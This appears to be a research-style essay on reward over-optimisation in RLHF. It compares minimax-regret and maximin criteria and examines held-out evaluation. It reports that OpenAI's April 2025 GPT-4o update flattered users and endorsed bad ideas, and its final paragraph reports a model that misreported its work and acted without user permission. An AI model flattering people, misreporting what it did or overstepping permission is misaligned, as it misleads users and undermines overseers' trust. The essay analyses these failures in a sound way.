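| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Minimax regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, penalised mean | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The soft version's peak is 0.16, or about 13%, higher than GRPO's. But the hard version, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most direct translation of the theory, did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, neither of which hedges. The improvement therefore depends on how they softened the bonus and let the budget grow, not only on using minimax regret as the criterion.

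The PPO and GRPO runs also had no entropy bonus, a standard reward term that favours varied output. The new bonus favours high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, so it probably increases variety too. Running GRPO with an entropy bonus would show how much of the improvement comes from the regret calculation.

The ensembles did worse than a single reward model, whereas Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. found that ensembles helped. One likely reason is that the five members were built on small language encoders such as DistilBERT and MiniLM, not on the network behind the main reward model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of ensembling with that of using weaker models.

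The maximin result is also specific to this set of plausible rewards. Over this set, maximin amounts to penalising the policy's highest response probability, whichever response that is. Pessimistic methods that lower scores where data are sparse use information that this version of maximin does not. One such method in the comparison, BSPO, assigns a low value to text unlike the reward model's training data. It peaked at 0.96, better than maximin but still below PPO.

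The appendix repeats the experiment with two other reward models. With the one that agrees with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods' gold curves were further apart. With the other, which agrees on 95.2%, the curves were close together. The choice of criterion matters less as the reward model improves, as the theory predicts, since a small budget leads back to the plug-in policy. Wang and colleagues plot these results without listing the peaks, so it is hard to say how much the method gained in each case.

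### What the gold model contributed

The gold model influenced the method even though it was never used in the policy updates. It labelled the comparisons used to train the learned reward. The paper suggests setting the starting budget by scoring a small pilot sample with both models and measuring how far they disagree, but according to the appendix, the growing budget in the reported runs was α times the KL divergence, with no starting amount. The gold model also scored the validation set used to tune α and the temperature. For the soft version with a growing budget, the search covered 20 combinations of these two settings. The paper describes no similar search for the rival methods.

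A developer who works with human preferences has no gold model, and would have to pay people to rate responses from each candidate run. With those ratings, the developer could also retrain the reward model or find the point where an ordinary GRPO run peaks. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of ratings, with no restriction on how they are used.

Comparing peaks likewise assumes that the developer knows when to stop. The gold reward can still fall after the peak, and Wang and colleagues write that "all methods can deteriorate after drifting too far from the initial policy". Their method raised the peak in this experiment but did not remove over-optimisation. For a developer who can't see the gold curve, the gold reward at the end of a long run would be more informative than the peak.

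At the peak, the learned reward had risen by 2.53 and the gold reward by 1.43, a gap of 1.10. GRPO's gap is 1.53, and Wang and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that their method relies less than GRPO on errors in the learned reward. But the learned and gold reward models score on different scales, and rescaling either one would change the gaps without changing any policy. PPO's gap is also nearly as small, at 1.15.

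The experiment also doesn't measure maximum regret, because its single gold model represents only one state. A policy with low maximum regret gives up some reward in certain states to avoid large losses in others. In the three-response example, such a policy loses 0.06 if the learned rewards are exactly right. The gold model and the learned reward model are also both DeBERTa networks, so they may share errors that a person would notice.

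### A neighbourhood that ignores coverage

Manski's question about enlarged models also applies to the set of plausible rewards, because the set is a neighbourhood of the estimate and may not include every state the developer considers feasible. A budget calibrated on the initial policy's responses may be too small for the responses that training leads to. Letting the budget grow with the KL divergence is a sensible solution, but the states in the set then depend on the growth rate α.

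The set also treats an error on a common response like an error on a rare one, although raters have usually seen far more of the common kind. In the three-response example adapted from Huang and colleagues, a rare, mediocre response had a higher learned reward than an excellent one, and the learned reward's total error was 0.57. If the set allows exactly that much error, the minimax-regret policy gives the mediocre response 56% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the plug-in policy. But the chi-squared rule behind InferenceTimePessimism, with β = 0.1, gives the mediocre response only 2% of the time and gets 0.99, because it limits how much more likely a rare response can become.

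The opponent can also use the full budget on every prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that this lets them solve each prompt separately, which makes the mathematics tractable. The same freedom lets the opponent treat every prompt as the one on which the reward model fails worst. Pessimism failed for the same reason in Hanneke and colleagues' Example 3.

### Worst-case reward or worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues argue that maximin is too cautious. In support, they prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the maximin policy. But under that condition the highest-scoring response is also the best one, so the plug-in policy does at least as well as both, and a developer has no need to hedge.

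Fiechtner and Blanchet make a similar case with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is uncertain but averages about 100. The plug-in rule orders 116.60 papers and the maximin rule 111.54. The plug-in order earns more than the maximin order across much of the neighbourhood of plausible demand distributions, and its advantage there is larger than its shortfall elsewhere. The maximin rule orders less to guard against unsold papers, but these cost little compared with missed sales.

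Over-optimisation reverses these stakes if the developer already has a good reference policy and a bad response does real harm. Wang and colleagues also analyse a set of plausible rewards that does account for coverage, by weighting each error by the response's share of the data. Their bound on the maximin policy's regret depends on how well the data cover the best policy, whereas their bound for minimax regret depends on how well the data cover the differences between the best policy and its plausible rivals. The second bound can be smaller when these policies are similar, but it can be far larger if one of the rivals gives a response that the data hardly cover.

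Suppose that response A makes up 99.9% of the data and has a learned reward of 1.0, while B makes up 0.1% and has a learned reward of 0.8. If the weighted error is at most 0.001, A's reward is almost certain, but B's could be wrong by a full point. The plug-in and maximin policies always give A. The minimax-regret policy gives B 40% of the time, despite B's poor coverage and lower learned reward, because B might be worth 1.8. If B is actually worth −0.2, the minimax-regret policy earns 0.52, while a reference policy that matched the data would have earned almost 1.0.

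Kurtz and van Parys (2026) call this kind of behaviour a paradox in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. When a prediction has no reliable error bounds, as is usual in machine learning, minimising worst-case regret can lead to a more optimistic decision than the plug-in rule. Their alternative compares a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss achievable by someone who knew the prediction error, and controls the gap for every possible size of error at once. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that optimism can be right when the possible gains exceed the possible losses. This seems reasonable for a newsvendor with cheap papers, but less so for a developer who would rather keep a good policy than gamble on an untested kind of response.

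Such a developer could directly maximise the worst-case improvement over the reference policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses worst-case improvement as one of two criteria for assigning people to social programmes. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reference policy is uniform and the budget is again 0.5. The plug-in policy then guarantees no improvement, the minimax-regret policy guarantees 0.09 and the maximin policy guarantees 0.07. The best possible guarantee is 0.10, from giving A two thirds of the time and B one third. Because this criterion uses only differences in reward, it also doesn't depend, as maximin does, on constants that comparisons can't determine.

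### When the data leave the answer open

The choice of criterion matters most under partial identification. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a policy maker who chooses between the status quo and a new policy. The data are normally distributed, and even an unlimited amount may not reveal which option is better.

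In one of their examples, the policy maker has an estimate of the new policy's effect in a similar country, with a standard error of 3.9. The effect at home could be up to 18.75 higher or lower than the effect there. Under maximin, the policy maker keeps the status quo however large the estimate is, because the state space always includes states in which the new policy does harm. The maximin policy for responses A, B and C used the learned rewards only because its set of plausible rewards was centred on them, whereas Wald's state space is fixed before the data arrive.

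Minimax regret does use the estimate here, but it doesn't determine a single rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules share the smallest maximum regret when the possible difference between the countries exceeds about 1.25 standard errors. If the estimate is 20, one of these rules gives the new policy to everybody and another gives it to 92% of people. Any such rule has to randomise for some estimates if it relies only on the similar country's estimate and never becomes less favourable to the policy as that estimate rises. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the rule that randomises least often, since governments may be reluctant to treat similar people differently.

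Randomising is less of a problem for a language model, which already samples its responses. The lack of a unique answer is a bigger problem, because two developers could apply minimax regret to the same data and train noticeably different policies.

The table below illustrates Chernoff's objection that minimax regret depends on the menu of options. The first two rows repeat the invented example used to introduce Wald's criteria, and the third adds a specialised policy that does well only in State 2.

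| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret without the specialised policy | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference policy | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Use the optimised policy | 9 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Use the specialised policy | 0 | 9 | 0 | – | 9 |

Without the specialised policy, minimax regret selects the optimised policy. Adding the specialised policy makes the optimised policy look much worse in State 2, so minimax regret selects the reference policy instead, even though nobody wants the specialised one. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one state can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable option.

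For a language model, the menu is the set of policies compared in the regret calculation. A developer who raises the limit on response length, or allows policies further from the reference policy, adds policies to the menu and may change the choice among the original ones. Maximin and the Bayesian criterion don't have this problem, because they score each policy independently of the others.

Manski points out that Chernoff supported his view only with his feeling that a reasonable criterion should ignore unwanted options. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that one can't use consistency axioms to settle such questions without considering the context of the decision. Manski himself replies that dependence on the menu need not lead anyone to a dominated choice. This is less reassuring under partial identification, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no rule is dominated in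 their setting, so avoiding dominated rules doesn't eliminate any.

Wald's criterion evaluates a rule before the data arrive, averaging over all the data sets that might occur, while Wang and colleagues start from a reward model that the developer has already fitted. The two approaches can recommend different policies. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out axioms for a version of minimax regret in which the best choice for one data set doesn't depend on what the rule would do with another.

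### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian developer, who averages over the plausible rewards, never needs to randomise and isn't affected by the menu. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* shows that any criterion based on regrets depends on the menu unless it amounts to averaging over states with some set of probabilities.

Averaging doesn't automatically make a policy cautious, though. A Bayesian considers only the mean reward of each response, so one whose beliefs are symmetric around the learned rewards would always give response A, as the plug-in policy does. Bayesian methods protect against over-optimisation only if the developer's probabilities reflect a reason to expect high scores to be inflated, as the shrinkage formula does for scores of unequal reliability.

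The statistician James Berger has argued that people should condition on the data they have, and that averaging over data they never saw is "bizarre". Manski replies that someone deciding which data to collect has to consider all the data sets that might result. A developer faces this decision when choosing which responses to send to raters. Manski adds that when Bayesians lack credible probabilities and use a default, their choice of default affects the decision. For a reward model, those probabilities would have to cover how wrong the scores could be on responses nobody has rated, which is also what the budget δ has to capture.

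## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what held-out tests can show

Developers use tests to decide whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the update did well in most of its tests. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The episode looks like over-optimisation, but OpenAI's explanation does not rule out other causes.

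### The release and the rollback

The fullest explanation of the April update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added fresher data, changes to memory and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

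| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (maths, coding, chat, personality) | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A dedicated test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

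OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and one who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea got the reply that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company edited the model's instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

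The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published before its May one, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In May it promised to test for sycophancy, value hands-on testing more, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

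### Was this over-optimisation?

OpenAI doesn't say that the update was a case of over-optimisation. It reports a change in the training objective, whereas over-optimisation comes from optimising a given objective too far. To show over-optimisation, OpenAI would have to score successive versions from one training run on both the learned reward and some better measure. It has published no such scores, and it hasn't said whether the new signal came from a reward model fitted to the ratings.

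Heavy optimisation can also worsen the effects of a bad objective. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts that reveal a user's false belief. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the belief earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another. If agreeing earns more, optimisation increases agreement, and stronger optimisation increases it further.

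The next table applies their formula to invented numbers to show how changes that look harmless separately could combine. Before the update, correcting the user gets 0.25 more reward than agreeing, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.10. The reference policy agrees 30% of the time, and τ, which sets the penalty for moving away from it, is 0.05.

| Changes made | Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | Share of answers that agree |
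|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.3% |
| Any one | −0.15 | 2% |
| Any two | −0.05 | 14% |
| All three | +0.05 | 54% |

Someone who tested each change separately would never see agreement above 2%. With all three changes, halving τ would raise agreement from 54% to 76%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the preference data, because optimisation can amplify a bias towards agreement but doesn't create it. In their experiments, reward gaps that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration. Their explanation fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard about OpenAI's teams, who blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. But this new signal can't be the whole explanation, because the March version, which predated the signal, was already sycophantic.

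MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, as another possible cause. OpenAI did reduce the problem by editing that prompt, but this doesn't show that the prompt caused it, because a prompt can also counteract a habit produced by training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a broader explanation, reporting that models also move their answers towards positions attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as reliable. Some sycophancy may therefore come from giving too much weight to anything in the conversation. That might be why memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it doesn't explain lavish praise.

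OpenAI later traced a different habit much more directly to a reward signal. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) compares training outputs containing these words with outputs from the same tasks without them. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that setting. A similar comparison of flattering and plain answers to the same prompts would show how much each of the April signals favoured flattery.

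### What held-out validation leaves out

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model on data that they held back from training. In K-fold validation, they split the data into K parts, fit the model K times with a different part left out each time, and average the errors on the omitted parts. In prediction contests, an organiser keeps the test data secret and scores every entry. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, which they revised in April 2025, argue that neither practice can yield general lessons about how a method will perform. ("OOS" stands for out-of-sample.)

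They would instead evaluate the whole procedure, from data to decision, over every feasible version of three things:

- the training sample, which could have turned out differently by chance
- the source population, which generates the training data
- the target population, to which the predictions will apply

In this version of Wald's framework, a state is a pair of source and target populations. For each state, the analyst simulates many training samples, applies the procedure to each, and calculates the expected regret in the target population. The calculation needs no test sample. Dominitz and Manski emphasise the target population because specifying it forces people to consider how the future may differ from the past.

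Their criticism seems too strong when a developer has already fitted a reward model. The developer wants to know how accurate that particular model is, and a large random sample from the target population would give a good estimate, whatever models other training samples might have produced. But a held-out sample usually comes from the source population, and optimisation is meant to make the target population different from the source.

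In RLHF, the source population is a mix of prompts, responses from the reference policy and raters' choices. The target population is the prompts people write after release, the optimised policy's responses, and the effects of those responses on people. Developers can sample the new responses from the policy, but they have to guess who will use the model, what for, and how good the responses really are.

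### A reward model that passes its test

Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and the possible answers are of three kinds. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain agreement | 28% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flattery | 2% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The developer draws pairs of answers from the reference policy, has them labelled correctly, and holds them back from training. Of the pairs with two different kinds of answer, 91% contain a correction and a plain agreement, and the reward model ranks all of these correctly. It misranks every pair that includes flattery, so its held-out accuracy is 91%. With more held-out pairs, the developer could measure this figure more precisely, but the figure itself would not change.

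The developer then optimises the policy under a KL penalty.

| | Reference policy | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that flatter | 2% | 11% | 92% |
| Average learned reward | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Average true reward | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Reward model's accuracy on pairs from this policy | 91% | 39% | Under 1% |

The reward model is the same in every column. Its accuracy falls sharply because optimisation favours answers the model overrates, which were too rare in the held-out data to affect the average much. Labelling pairs from the optimised policy would expose the error. Reweighting the old pairs, as Ackermann and colleagues do, could also expose it if they included enough flattering answers.

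Neither remedy works if the raters prefer flattery. The held-out labels would then rank flattery first, and a reward model that matched them would score 100%. Fresh labels would have the same bias.

OpenAI's A/B test seems to have failed for this second reason, since it measured approval, which training had also rewarded. A shift in responses can't explain why the test missed the problem, because users were judging the updated model's own answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had warned that training and evaluation failures will be correlated when both rely on human approval.

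In Manski's terms, this is partial identification. If users would click the same buttons whether flattery helped or harmed them, the developer could not learn which was true from any number of clicks. Data on how often people return have a similar weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when researchers from OpenAI and MIT studied ChatGPT's emotional effects, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a symptom of these problems as well as a cause, but it is not a reliable sign of benefit.

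### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Held-out accuracy could still help in choosing a reward model to train against. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with nine reward models and the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the top-scoring response with a lower-ranked one and trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, then cast 12,190 votes comparing answers from unnamed models.

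The table lists each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the Arena score of the policy trained with it. A higher Arena score means people preferred the policy's answers more often.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
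| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.6. Llama scored 1178 without this training. Four of the nine reward models led to a slightly lower score, though the differences are within the margin of error. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a much better policy than its more accurate 20-billion-parameter model.

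Accuracy at predicting human preferences tracked the final scores better, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics and highlighted the best, so the optimizer's curse applies to this correlation too. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so there was little variation by which to judge that benchmark.

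A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as hard prompts or maths, predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This modestly supports Manski's advice to look beyond average performance.

The experiment was also a mild test of over-optimisation. All the training pairs came from the original Llama model, so no reward model had to score responses from a policy that training had already changed. Frick and colleagues note that PPO, which requires this, may lead to more over-optimisation.

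Other work finds a looser connection. In synthetic experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimised policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide for best-of-N, but that for RLHF a high score is necessary but not sufficient. This makes sense because best-of-N at moderate N returns responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often, while reinforcement learning can move much further from that policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs may mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from those pairs.

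### Fresh ratings, expert testers and staged releases

A developer could fairly reply to Dominitz and Manski that nobody can list every feasible reward function for a language model. Dominitz and Manski concede that their method is often computationally demanding and that no general technique exists for finding the best rule, though analysts can often evaluate the simple rules that people already use. The developer might instead check the states that seem to matter most by collecting ratings of the new model's answers, asking experts to use it, and releasing it to a few people first.

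OpenAI did versions of all three in April 2025. The A/B test was a staged release that collected fresh feedback, but its results were misleading. The expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the metrics, probably because they were judging the model's manner as well as whether they liked its answers. General release then exposed the problem in about two days, but by then the model was already on a service with 500 million weekly users.

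Listing every state is difficult, but that doesn't excuse leaving out a test for sycophancy, which even a short list of feasible failures would have included. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the company's published guidelines said models should avoid it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022.

A serious fault that affects a small group of users is harder to detect, because a developer who tracks only the average could miss it. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations with its model Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

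An ordinary A/B test has almost no chance of detecting harm to rarer groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update lowers these users' wellbeing by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1 and affects nobody else. Average wellbeing then falls by 0.0007. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 0.25 across users, an A/B test would need about two million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, even if it measured wellbeing perfectly. Testing conversations typical of vulnerable users would require a much smaller sample, but someone has to think of that group beforehand. Volunteers in an early trial may not include such users.

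Such checks can replace guesses about the new model's answers with observations, which makes them much more informative than held-out accuracy. They can't establish that approval reflects benefit, and they don't limit regret in states that nobody thought to check.

Developers also need to decide what to do when the checks disagree. A statistical decision function would already specify what to do when users like a model in an A/B test but experts are uneasy about it. OpenAI seems to have decided what to do in that case only when it arose. Its promise to let behavioural concerns block a launch despite good A/B results provides part of the missing rule.

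In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but wasn't always honest about what it had done, and sometimes pressed ahead without the user's permission. This time OpenAI acted on evidence of bad behaviour before the release, though nothing public links these faults to an over-optimised reward.
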